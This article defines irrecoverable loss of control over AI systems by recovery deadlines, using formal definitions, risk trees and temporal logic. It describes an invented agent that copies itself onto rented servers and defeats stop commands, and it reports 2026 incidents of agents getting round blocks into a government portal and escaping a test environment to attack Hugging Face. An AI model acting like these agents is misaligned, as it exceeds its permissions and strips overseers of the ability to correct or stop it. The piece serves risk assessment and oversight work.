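# Time-bounded definitions of irrecoverable loss of control over AI systems

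## What loss of control means and why recovery is given a deadline

Loss of control over an AI system means that the people entitled to run it can no longer correct it or shut it down. Under a time-bounded definition, the loss is irrecoverable if they have not regained that power within a set time, such as a day or a month. This kind of definition is useful to risk assessors who must estimate the probability of a serious loss, and to rule-makers who want a legal duty to begin at a definite point.

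In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, to order spare parts for its warehouses. At 9 a.m. on Monday, staff see it cancelling orders without instruction and send a stop command, which fails. The agent has started copies of itself on rented servers, under accounts the staff cannot close, and whenever they shut down one copy, another takes over. The hosting company cuts off the last copy at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the clock starts at the failed stop command, the *onset* is 9 a.m. on Monday and the *recovery time* is 72 hours. The same loss of control is irrecoverable if the time limit, or *horizon*, is one day, but recoverable if it is one week.

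### Control as a working ability

Few writers on loss of control explain what control is first, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They deliberately define it broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control through, say, a disrupted food supply without any AI system having gained it. An assessor who has to measure how long a loss of control lasts needs a narrower definition. Control in this sense is the working ability of authorised humans to correct an AI system or shut it down, and either ability is enough. Correction covers any change to what the system does, whether through new instructions, altered permissions, retraining or replacement. Shutdown ends the operation of the system and all its copies.

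The word *working* distinguishes the ability to stop a system from the right to stop it. From Monday to Thursday, the warehouse company had the right to stop its agent, because it owned the agent and employed people to supervise it. Those people could shut down individual copies, but the agent kept running. Chin and colleagues describe a control loop made up of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and a break at any point is enough to lose the ability. For example, staff won't intervene if they see no alarm, and a committee that needs four days to authorise a shutdown can't stop the system within a three-day horizon.

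Legal texts tend to blur the difference. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for relying on human oversight to make AI governable, without evidence that it does and without clear requirements for the oversight. The paper adds that the code of practice meant to fill this gap does not do so. An assessor who took a named supervisor and a written stop procedure as proof of control would make the same mistake. Better evidence is that somebody has issued a stop command to the system, in something like its present state, and it worked.

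The word *authorised* also matters, because a system can be under one party's control but not another's. If thieves copy a model and run it on their own machines, the developer cannot switch that copy off and so has lost control of it, even though the thieves can.

### What the official wordings count

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found no agreement. They focused most on two that came out of large consultations, one in the EU's code for makers of general-purpose AI and the other in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by an international group of experts. The two definitions differ on whether a loss that people can recover from counts as loss of control, which is the difference that matters most for a deadline.

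The EU's wording stands in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), accepts adherence as a way of showing compliance with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed. Loss of control there means risks "from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Nothing in the phrase concerns getting the ability back, so the warehouse case qualifies from the first failed stop command, whatever happens on Thursday. (The "or" is awkward. It is unclear whether operators who can no longer modify a model but can still switch it off have lost control.)

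Elsewhere, the same chapter lists being "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that may contribute to a risk being systemic. This covers changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy, but the chapter gives no figure for the time. The glossary treats a serious incident as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related risks. This definition does not require anyone to have regained control.

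The 2025 International AI Safety Report defined loss of control more strictly, as systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The 2025 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that grew out of expert meetings in Singapore, used nearly the same wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) kept that wording and dropped only a reference to artificial general intelligence.

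Whether there is a clear path depends on what people know at the time. On Monday the warehouse staff may have seen no way to regain control, and by Wednesday the hosting company may have had a plan. Under this wording, whether the incident counts as a loss of control can change between those two days, and two careful assessors with different information can disagree and both be right.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) no longer mentions a path to regaining control. In its scenarios, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition includes some recoverable losses, if recovery is costly enough. Three days in which a government cuts power to a region to shut down the servers might qualify, but three days of cancelled spare parts hardly would. The report does not define "extremely costly". The word "anyone's"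 excludes the stolen model, since the thieves control it, while the EU's wording could be read either way.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) splits the 2026 wording into two categories, losses of control that are extremely costly to recover from and losses that are impossible to recover from, and gives each its own policy. The first calls for a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and then recover. A response plan can't help with the second, so the effort has to go into prevention. Gruetzemacher also argues that security engineering, such as human-controlled physical shutdown of energy infrastructure, can move a scenario from impossible to extremely costly. If that is right, whether recovery is possible depends on what responders have built before the incident as well as on the AI system, and they may find out only by trying to recover during the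 incident.

Other definitions vary more widely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes the Institute for Security and Technology's description of a system whose operator can no longer constrain unwanted outcomes or return it to an earlier safe state, a condition that can be temporary. Stix and colleagues cite a US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which operating beyond the scope a system's designers intended would be enough to count as loss of control. They also cite the Gladstone Action Plan of 2024, where the term covers only a system so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". In aviation, loss of control can mean an aircraft's departure from its intended flightpath, which pilots can sometimes correct.

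None of these definitions specifies a length of time, and no other published definition of AI loss of control appears to. Stix and colleagues grade losses by severity and persistence, but they define persistence as how hard the harm is to interrupt.

### Event trees, end states and core damage

The missing number becomes a practical problem when someone tries to estimate a probability. Safety engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often bad outcomes occur, tracing the sequences of events that lead to them and assigning a figure to each step. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose the same two steps for AI, building scenarios that run from hazard to harm and then estimating how likely and how harmful each one is.

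One of the standard tools is the event tree. The analyst starts from an initiating event, asks in order whether each safeguard works, and draws a branch for each answer. Every path finishes in an *end state*, a defined outcome at which the analyst stops following the sequence and counts it.

To return to the warehouse agent with made-up figures, suppose that across a large fleet such agents start unauthorised copies twice a year. The stop command misses some of the copies one time in ten. When it does, closing the known accounts fails one time in five. When both fail, the hosting company needs more than three days in one case out of four. Multiplying these figures gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01 such outcomes a year, or one a century.

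Each fraction has to account for the failures before it, and Touzet and colleagues warn that published estimates tend to overlook this kind of dependence. An agent that has obtained an administrator's password might defeat both the stop command and the account closures. If the closures fail every time the stop command does, the result is 0.05 a year, five times as high.

An analyst also has to decide where the tree ends. Nuclear engineers have long stopped short of the final harm. People fear death, illness and abandoned land from a reactor accident, and these depend on whether the containment building holds, which way the wind blows and how quickly people leave. The first stage of a reactor assessment therefore usually stops at core damage, where the fuel has overheated enough to fail or melt. Analysts report how often they expect core damage per year of reactor operation. Later stages cover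 what escapes and whom it hurts.

Core damage can happen without the final harm. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation got out. Analysts still count the accident as core damage. They find the measure useful because a severe release from a reactor core nearly always follows core damage, and because the frequency of core damage depends largely on pumps, valves, power supplies and operators, which the industry has records on.

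A loss of control that has outlasted its deadline can serve as the same kind of intermediate outcome. Barrett and colleagues report that most writers treat loss of control as a hazardous state which may lead to harm, though they also cite a view that losing control is itself a psychological harm, whatever follows. On the majority view, an assessor can count overdue losses first and work out the damage afterwards. The parallel with the reactor is weaker in one respect, because melted fuel is physically different from intact fuel and does not go back. Even though the assessor's label has changed, an agent may be exactly the same at hour 73 as it was at hour 71.

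### Why the end state needs a deadline

If the last branch of the warehouse tree read "control never returns", the multiplication would still work, but no record could supply that branch's fraction. Although a single recovery would refute the claim that control will never return, waiting could never confirm it, because control absent for a year might come back in the second. In the worst scenarios, where humanity does not survive, nobody is left to record the result. By contrast, somebody can check whether control stayed lost for more than three days once three days have passed, and drills, simulations and real incidents all supply cases to count.

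Regulators would need such a count before they could cap the risk. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers model their risks and regulators compare the results with tolerance levels fixed in advance. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative thresholds found in aviation and nuclear power. A ceiling of one event in ten thousand years can't be applied until the company and the regulator agree on which events fall under it.

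A time limit can be checked during an incident, while operators are still deciding whether to escalate. A cost threshold of, say, a billion dollars would also make "extremely costly" measurable, and it would be closer to what people care about, but the total would be known too late. Costs accumulate for years after an incident, and the parties will dispute individual items. Some of the costs also come from the response itself, since Gruetzemacher's stronger containment measures include shutting down networks and power.

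Some researchers doubt that such probabilities are very useful. Barrett and colleagues cite work arguing that classic probabilistic methods cannot handle loss of control in complex systems that include AI, and that assessors need new methods. The objection is strongest when the system works against its operators. Unlike a faulty valve, the adversary in Gruetzemacher's worst cases adapts to the people trying to regain control, so past drills may be a poor guide to the next incident. A deadline gives assessors an outcome they can agree on, but their estimate of how often it occurs may still be badly off.

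Time-bounded definitions lose the ordinary meaning of *irrecoverable*, which is beyond recovery. With a three-day horizon, a loss of control is irrecoverable if recovery takes longer than three days, so a loss that ends on the fourth day is classed with one that never ends. The definitions also don't account for what the system does in the meantime. They include an idle agent that nobody can reach for a week but exclude an agent that wrecks a power grid in the hour before its operators stop it.

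A recovery deadline also fits gradual losses of control poorly. Casper and Mindermann include cases in which people passively cede control, which may take years and have no clear date from which to start counting. Someone also has to choose the deadline. On the same evidence, a later deadline can only lower the estimated probability of irrecoverable loss or leave it unchanged, so an assessor who wants a lower estimate can choose a later deadline.

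## Stating the definition exactly

Two assessors who look at the same incident should arrive at the same recovery time. For that they need a common way of recording it. The simplest is a function of time, C(t), which equals 1 when authorised humans have control at time t and 0 when they don't. For the warehouse agent, C(t) is 1 until 9 a.m. on Monday, 0 from then until 9 a.m. on Thursday, and 1 afterwards. (How anyone establishes these values is a separate matter, and a harder one.)

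### Onset, hold period and recovery time

Besides C(t) and the horizon T, the definition has three parts:

- The *onset*, t₀, is the moment when C(t) falls from 1 to 0, provided that humans had control up to then either since the system started or for at least one hold period.
- The *hold period*, h, is how long regained control must last before it counts as regained.
- The *recovery time*, R, is the smallest r ≥ 0 for which C(t) = 1 at every moment from t₀ + r up to, but not including, t₀ + r + h. If no such r exists, R is infinite.

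A loss of control is *irrecoverable at horizon T* if R > T.

This formula is an illustration, not an established standard, and another author could set some of its details differently. R runs to the start of the hold period, so with a hold period of 24 hours the warehouse agent still has a recovery time of 72 hours, although the staff can't be sure of it until Friday morning. Counting to the end of the hold period would also work, but it would add h to every recovery time, so a horizon chosen under one convention would be wrong under the other. A loss counts as irrecoverable only if R exceeds T, so control that returns exactly at the deadline is in time.

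Removing any part of the definition causes a problem. Without a horizon, only an infinite R would count as irrecoverable. Without an agreed onset, two assessors could report different recovery times for the same incident, because one might start the clock at the failed stop command on Monday and the other at the agent's first unauthorised copy, perhaps on Sunday night. Without a hold period, one minute of control would count as recovery. If the staff could stop every copy at noon on the tenth day but not at 12:01, R would be about ten days, even though they had no control for the rest of the month.

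Brief returns of this kind are a realistic worry with AI systems. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system may leave dormant clones on other devices, or restart itself once responders relax the containment. A hold period reveals only the copies that become active before it ends, so it can't prove that no dormant copy exists.

### A timeline with intermittent control

In a variant of the warehouse case, with invented times, the staff close the agent's rented accounts at hour 20. At hour 26, an idle copy with another provider starts placing orders and ignores the stop command. The staff get control back at hour 50, lose it to another copy at hour 60, and regain it for good at hour 72.

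| Hours since onset | C(t) | Length of the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0 | 20 hours |
| 20 to 26 | 1 | 6 hours |
| 26 to 50 | 0 | 24 hours |
| 50 to 60 | 1 | 10 hours |
| 60 to 72 | 0 | 12 hours |
| 72 onwards | 1 | no end |

With a hold period of 4 hours, control is back at hour 20, so R is 20 hours. The failures at hours 26 and 60 each have their own onset, because the staff had control for more than 4 hours before each one, so the record contains three losses of control, with recovery times of 20, 24 and 12 hours. With a hold period of 24 hours, neither of the short stretches of control is long enough to count as recovery, so the record contains a single loss with a recovery time of 72 hours.

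At a horizon of two days, the shorter hold period gives three recoverable losses and the longer one gives a single irrecoverable loss. Neither assessor has made a mistake, so a recovery time means little without its hold period. For a given onset, lengthening the hold period can only raise R or leave it unchanged, because any stretch of control that lasts 24 hours also lasts 4. The drawback of the longer hold period is that R includes 16 hours in which the staff had control.

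Reducing control to 1 or 0 also loses information, because people may be able to correct some of what a system does but not all of it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) models agents that are meant to accept correction and shutdown, and it uses a graded "control meter" instead. The meter runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete loss of control, and each action the agent takes raises it by an amount that depends on the action's risk, plus random noise. The meter can show slow erosion, which C(t) does not show until it drops to 0. To get a recovery time from the meter, however, someone would have to choose the reading at which control counts as lost, which would turn it back into C(t). The meter also never falls except through noise, so the model has no process by which humans regain control.

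### Recovery deadlines in other fields

Engineers already write recovery deadlines into formal specifications for drones, cars and networks. The closest match to the definition above comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, who were working on machines under computer control. They used signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating requirements on measurements that change over time. Their formula is

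¬φ **U**[0,α] **G**[0,β) φ

The letter φ (phi) stands for any requirement, such as a drone staying at least 1.5 metres from the nearest building, and ¬φ means that the drone is breaking it. **U** means "until", and its interval [0,α] means that the change must come no later than time α. **G** means "always", so **G**[0,β) φ means that the requirement holds continuously for a duration β. The round bracket excludes the final instant, when the drone may break the requirement again. The whole formula means that the drone breaks the requirement until, within time α, it begins a period of at least β in which it meets the requirement. Replacing φ with "humans have control", α with T and β with h gives a condition very close to R being at most T.

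Chen and colleagues' formula and the recovery time R differ when control returns and is then lost again. In the formula, the requirement must stay broken until the lasting stretch begins, so only the first return can count. On the warehouse timeline with a hold period of 24 hours, the first return lasts only 6 hours, so the formula is false whatever the deadline. R matches another formula, **F**[0,α] **G**[0,β) φ, where **F** means "at some moment within". This formula counts any return that begins within the deadline and lasts for the hold period.

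Chen and colleagues considered this alternative, which they call stability, but rejected it because they wanted more than a yes-or-no answer. They score a system with two numbers: how long before the deadline it recovered, and how long beyond β the recovery lasted. If a system recovered several times, it would be unclear which recovery to score. With a 48-hour deadline and a 24-hour hold period, the warehouse timeline scores (28, −18), since the first return came 28 hours early and ended 18 hours too soon. In one of their drone simulations, the drone met a delivery requirement 0.2 seconds after a 4-second deadline and then kept to it for 65 seconds longer than required. A yes-or-no rule would treat that near miss the same as a total failure. For sorting losses of control, though, a failed first attempt followed by a lasting second one ought to count as a late recovery, so the stability formula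 fits better. *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) presents the same pairing of a recovery limit and a minimum duration as a tool for wireless networks.

Nigam and Talcott (2023) set a recovery deadline for automated vehicles in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*. They grade each situation as safer, safe, unsafe or bad. When a car drops from "safer" to "safe", a simpler and more trusted controller takes over and must return the car to "safer" within t clock ticks without passing through "bad". In one pedestrian-crossing scenario with ticks of a tenth of a second, they used their software to show that the car could miss a limit of four ticks and to prove that it would always meet a limit of five. The definition of R has no similar ban on "bad" states.

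As an alternative to requiring the recovery to last, they suggest setting the level that counts as recovered well below the level of risk that triggers the takeover, which also keeps the car from switching back and forth between controllers. An assessor of AI systems could similarly require more for recovery than a working stop command, for example that the staff have also accounted for every copy. This would complement a hold period but could hardly replace it, because the staff may have missed a copy.

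*Time-Bounded Resilience* (Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues, 2024) counts its deadline from the start of a plan rather than from a disruption. Its running example is a researcher travelling to a conference despite delayed flights and changes to the programme. A plan is (n, a, b)-resilient if the traveller can reach the goal within a + b time steps of starting, despite up to n disruptions, all of which fall in the first a steps. The last b steps are the recovery time. A traveller whose flight is delayed early therefore has longer to recover than one delayed at step a. A loss-of-control definition that worked this way would give operators more time to recover from early failures than from late ones, which is a reason for counting from the onset of the failure instead.

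None of these papers was written to define loss of control over AI, and they apply only in part. Their requirements describe what a machine is doing, such as how far it is from a wall, which a sensor can often measure directly, whereas C(t) describes what people could do if they tried. Their guarantees also depend on assumptions about what can go wrong. For example, *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) describes a protective layer of software, called a shield, that guarantees recovery within T time units, provided that the system suffers a single temporary fault of a kind the engineers have modelled.

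*GeoShield* (2025) comes closer to the AI case because it allows for an adversary who attacks a new part of a network just before the previous part recovers. If recovery from one fault takes at most D, and the adversary can cause at most F faults, the whole network recovers within F × D. An AI agent that can keep renting servers has no obvious limit on F, so this formula gives no obvious limit on recovery time.

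### Why a deadline makes the claim testable

Computer scientists have a precise way of separating claims about the indefinite future from claims that somebody can check. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states. A *safety* property rules out some bad event, such as two processes entering a section of code that only one may use at a time. If a run violates the property, there is an identifiable point at which it does so, and nothing later can undo the violation. A *liveness* property requires some good event, such as the program finishing. No finite part of a run is beyond remedy in this case, because the good event may still come. (Their footnote quotes Cicero: while there's life there's hope.)

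"Control will eventually return" is a liveness property, so even ten years without control would not refute it. "Control will never return" is a safety property. This is the claim that no record could confirm in the warehouse event tree.

Adding a deadline makes it possible to refute the claim that control will return. "Control will return within 48 hours" is false once 48 hours pass without a return, and it stays false even if control comes back the next day. Henzinger (1992) drew attention to this effect of deadlines in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*. A guarantee that something good will eventually happen is a classic liveness property, but a guarantee that it will happen within a set time behaves in many ways like a safety property, because time keeps passing whatever the system does.

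The hold period is needed for the opposite verdict, that control has been recovered. If regained control had to last for ever, nobody could confirm a recovery, because another dormant copy could always become active later. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, explain such cases with an imaginary observer, the "ghost monitor", who watches a run step by step and tracks which verdicts are still possible. If the claim is that control will return for good, with no deadline, both verdicts remain possible for ever. A finite horizon and a finite hold period together guarantee that one of them is eventually ruled out.

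| Claim | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control will return at some point | Yes | No |
| Control will never return | No | Yes |
| Control will return for good | No | No |
| Control will return within T, for good | No | Yes |
| Control will return within T and last for h | Yes | Yes |

The last claim is settled no later than T + h after onset. On the warehouse timeline, with a two-day horizon and a 24-hour hold period, it is settled at hour 48, because the staff have no control then and no earlier return of control is still in its hold period. Had they regained control at hour 47, they would have had to wait until hour 71 to learn whether it counted. A rule that attaches duties to an irrecoverable loss therefore needs to state what applies until the claim is settled.

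Questions about shorter horizons can be answered while the incident is still going on. If staff have had no control for the first 30 hours, R is already above 24. But Henzinger and colleagues show that no finite record can refute a claim about the average response time over an endless run, so a definition based on average recovery time would bring back the problem that the deadline removes.

Judging a record afterwards is different from predicting it. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can take an arbitrary agent and its environment and determine whether the agent will ever resist correction. The proof uses an agent that idles while it runs some other program and misbehaves only if that program finishes. A procedure that could always predict the misbehaviour could also determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. This obstacle disappears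 if the question covers only a fixed number of steps. This limit on steps restricts how far ahead a checker looks for a violation, not how long humans have to recover from one. It also presupposes a complete description of the agent and its surroundings, which nobody has for a deployed AI system and the internet.

### How the count changes with the horizon

Take two horizons, T₁ and T₂, with T₁ shorter than T₂. If R is greater than T₂, it is also greater than T₁. Every loss of control that is irrecoverable at the longer horizon is therefore irrecoverable at the shorter one, or in set notation

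{R > T₂} ⊆ {R > T₁}

Lengthening the horizon can reduce the number of losses that count as irrecoverable but never increase it. Suppose a company has recorded five losses of control. It recovered from four of them after 5, 30, 72 and 200 hours, and the fifth is still going on after two months. Four of the losses are irrecoverable with a one-day horizon, two with a horizon of three days or one week, and one with a 30-day horizon. Ban Kirigin and colleagues note the same nesting for successful recovery, since a plan that is resilient with recovery time b is also resilient with any longer recovery time.

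The result depends on keeping everything else fixed, including the rule for onset and the hold period. It can fail if the hold period grows with the horizon. Suppose an assessor always sets the hold period at a quarter of the horizon. On the warehouse timeline, a 24-hour horizon gives a hold period of 6 hours. The stretch from hour 20 to hour 26 is just long enough, so the loss is recoverable. A 48-hour horizon gives a hold period of 12 hours. Neither of the short stretches lasts that long, so R rises to 72 hours and the loss is irrecoverable at the longer horizon. Anyone who wants to compare results across horizons should use the same hold period throughout.

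As the horizon T grows, the definition approaches permanent loss. A loss stops counting once T reaches its recovery time R, so only losses with an infinite R count at every horizon. These losses are permanent only in the sense that control never returns for a full hold period. If the hold period is 24 hours, an agent that its operators can stop for just one hour a day, every day forever, has an infinite recovery time.

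Even a long horizon may count some losses that are not permanent. In *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems*, Özkan and Würdemann (2021) studied a similar question in models where a system moves from state to state in steps. They separate whether the system can recover within a given number of steps, k, from whether any such k exists. In their example, a supply chain with one warehouse and two shops can always have its product back in stock within 17 steps. For a restricted class of models, their algorithm finds the smallest k that always suffices or determines that none exists.

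If recoverable losses of control over AI systems had a known maximum duration, a finite record could show that any loss lasting longer was permanent. Nobody knows of such a maximum, and there may not be one even if every loss eventually ends, because some could last a year, some ten years and some a hundred, with no longest case.

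## Deciding when loss begins and when control is back

The formula for the recovery time R treats C(t) as known. In a real incident nobody can measure C(t) directly, so assessors have to use logs, alarms and the outcomes of individual commands to work out when it fell to 0 and when it returned to 1.

### Three possible onsets

An assessor could time the loss of control from when the operators actually lost the ability to correct or stop the system, when they noticed something was wrong, or when they first tried to intervene and failed. In the original warehouse story, noticing and failing happened together, at 9 a.m. on Monday. In a variant with invented times, the agent starts its first copy on a rented server at 10 p.m. on Sunday, and from then on no stop command would reach every copy. Staff see the cancelled orders at 9 a.m. on Monday, spend some hours checking whether a colleague had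 asked for them, and send a stop command at 3 p.m., which fails. They regain control for good at noon on Thursday.

| Onset chosen | Clock starts | Recovery time | At a 72-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in fact lose control | Sunday, 10 p.m. | 86 hours | Irrecoverable |
| Staff notice a problem | Monday, 9 a.m. | 75 hours | Irrecoverable |
| A stop command fails | Monday, 3 p.m. | 69 hours | Recoverable |

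If the staff had sent the stop command as soon as they saw the cancelled orders, it would have failed at 9 a.m., and the recovery time counted from that failure would have been 75 hours. Their six-hour delay changed the classification of the loss from irrecoverable to recoverable, even though they did not regain control any sooner.

A failed command is good evidence of lost control because it tests the ability that the definition is about, but it is a poor starting point for the definition's time period. If operators never try to stop the system, the period never begins. A single failure may also come from a mistyped command or a dropped connection, so an assessor would want to see the command fail twice.

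Counting from when someone notices the loss of control is fairer to the response team, which can't act on something it doesn't know about, and the team's messages usually show when that was. But the count starts later for a company with poor monitoring, which could shorten its measured recovery times by switching off alarms. The hours before anyone notices may also decide the outcome. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

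The formula requires the time when control was actually lost, which doesn't depend on how alert or decisive the operators were. But someone has to reconstruct that time, sometimes months later, from logs that the system may have been able to alter.

One workable rule, offered as an illustration and not an established standard, is to count from when control was actually lost and to use a range of possible times where the logs leave doubt. The onset can't be earlier than the last time a stop or a correction demonstrably worked, or later than the first time one really failed. Suppose the warehouse staff last tested their stop command successfully at 5 p.m. on Friday. Without any logs, R lies somewhere between 69 and 139 hours. The loss is therefore irrecoverable at a one-day horizon and recoverable at a one-week horizon, but its status at 72 hours is uncertain. When the horizon falls within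 the range, the cautious choice is to assume the earliest possible onset, which also gives operators a reason to test often. However, if a company tested only once a month, almost every loss would count as irrecoverable at 72 hours, including some that lasted an afternoon.

### The Medicare breach of June 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported the company's statement that the task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, then found a way into the non-public side of the portal,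 ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the agent as getting round repeated blocks, while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

Most of the dates come from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The timeline below follows Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except for the announcement, which comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

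| Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
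| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

(Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

The table has no entry for containment. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published when the agent's run ended, or whether a person ended it. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had "established ongoing access", which suggests that the intrusion stopped when the run did. But OpenAI also reported no evidence in that email that the model had accessed credentials, which IT-Online's account of the later statement lists among the things the model retrieved. The security work that Services Australia had under way by 14 September could fix the portal's vulnerability, but it did not give anyone control of the agent.

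Whether this was a loss of control depends on what a working ability includes. The agent did things that OpenAI had not authorised, as the company accepts in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). That would be enough to count as a loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also requires that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI tried to stop the agent and failed. The official description is also cautious. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) refers to "mis-aligned activity" that resulted in a cyber incident, and does not mention control.

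The opposing argument is that an off switch is no use to people who don't know they need it. Chin and colleagues' control loop breaks if sensing fails, and sensing seems to have failed completely here, since OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of runs. On that view, OpenAI lost control when the agent exceeded its limits. The loss would have ended with the run, because a stopped agent leaves nothing to correct. So the 54 days until OpenAI documented the breach are the detection time, and R was probably far shorter.

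The incident is best described as a serious failure of monitoring and, if an operator who cannot see what an agent is doing counts as having lost control, also as a loss of control of unknown and probably short duration. Nothing published shows that the loss was irrecoverable at a 72-hour horizon. Services Australia could not have lost control of the agent because it never had it. Chin and colleagues stress that any claim about control has to specify who holds it and at what level.

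Two of the possible onsets work poorly in this case. If the clock starts when the operator notices, it starts on or shortly before 12 August, apparently weeks after the run had ended, when there is no loss left to time. If it starts at a failed stop command, it never starts. Only a clock that starts at the actual onset can time a loss that begins and ends while nobody is watching.

OpenAI was reviewing old runs because of a more serious incident in July, when models it was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers call the attack the first real-world loss-of-control scenario. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, drawing on Reuters, dates the first escape attempts to 9 July and the breach of Hugging Face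 to between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's staff found the traces in their logs on 18 and 19 July.

If the loss of control ended when the breach did, which nobody has established, it lasted at most 72 hours counting from 11 July and at least 72 hours counting from 9 July. So even an assessor who counts from the actual onset has to decide which event was the loss. An escape attempt that the staff could still have blocked is too early. The moment the models reached the open internet, sometime between the two dates, is a better candidate.

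### Reporting periods in law

If the clock starts when control is actually lost, a deadline can pass before anyone discovers the loss. Had the Medicare agent still been running beyond OpenAI's control on 12 August, a 72-hour horizon would have expired 51 days earlier. It would still make sense to classify the loss as irrecoverable, but not to require action within those 72 hours. A rule-maker who wants both to classify losses and to impose duties therefore needs two clocks, one starting at onset for the classification and one starting at discovery for the duties.

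Existing laws start the clock at discovery. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most capable models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they find that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours, again based on what the developer knows rather than when the incident began.

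All these periods limit how long a developer may wait before notifying the state, not how long it may take to regain control. A developer that reports within an hour has met the deadline even if it never recovers its system. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is therefore no precedent for a 72-hour horizon.

OpenAI's notice to Australia would have missed these deadlines. Counting from 12 August, 72 hours would have run out on 15 August and 15 days on 27 August, but OpenAI sent the email on 10 September. However, SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Any report would also have gone to California rather than Australia.

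Australia may introduce its own reporting rule. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported on 10 November that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The commitment looks weaker in EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), which reports that the government has accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, but has set no start date and imposed no new duty so far. For now, companies decide how quickly to report. In October, an Anthropic executive told a parliamentary hearing that his firm would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

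A legal threshold would also have to define what triggers the duty. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in industry safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An irrecoverable loss at a stated horizon could be the threshold for escalation, but the first notice should come well before the horizon expires.

### When control counts as back

People can dispute when a loss of control ends as easily as when it begins. Five situations cause most of the difficulty, and the rules suggested for them are again illustrations.

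Copies of the agent may still be running elsewhere, and control is not back while any of them is beyond the operators' reach. The warehouse company would have to trace the agent's payments, accounts and network traffic, and show that each copy they lead to has stopped or obeys commands again. The objection is that the company can never prove it found every copy. A stricter rule, that no copy may exist anywhere, would leave a loss open forever because of one file on an unplugged disk. Counting only running copies avoids this, but relies on the hold period to cover dormant ones.

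Operators who can switch a system off but can't change what it does while it runs still have control under the definition, which requires only one of these abilities. This rule is easy to defend for the warehouse agent, because the staff could replace it with a spreadsheet. Replacement is itself a form of correction, so anyone with an off switch and a usable substitute has both abilities. The rule is harder to defend when nobody can replace the system and operators must choose between behaviour they don't want and no service at all. An assessor can keep the rule and still record separate recovery times for shutdown and correction.

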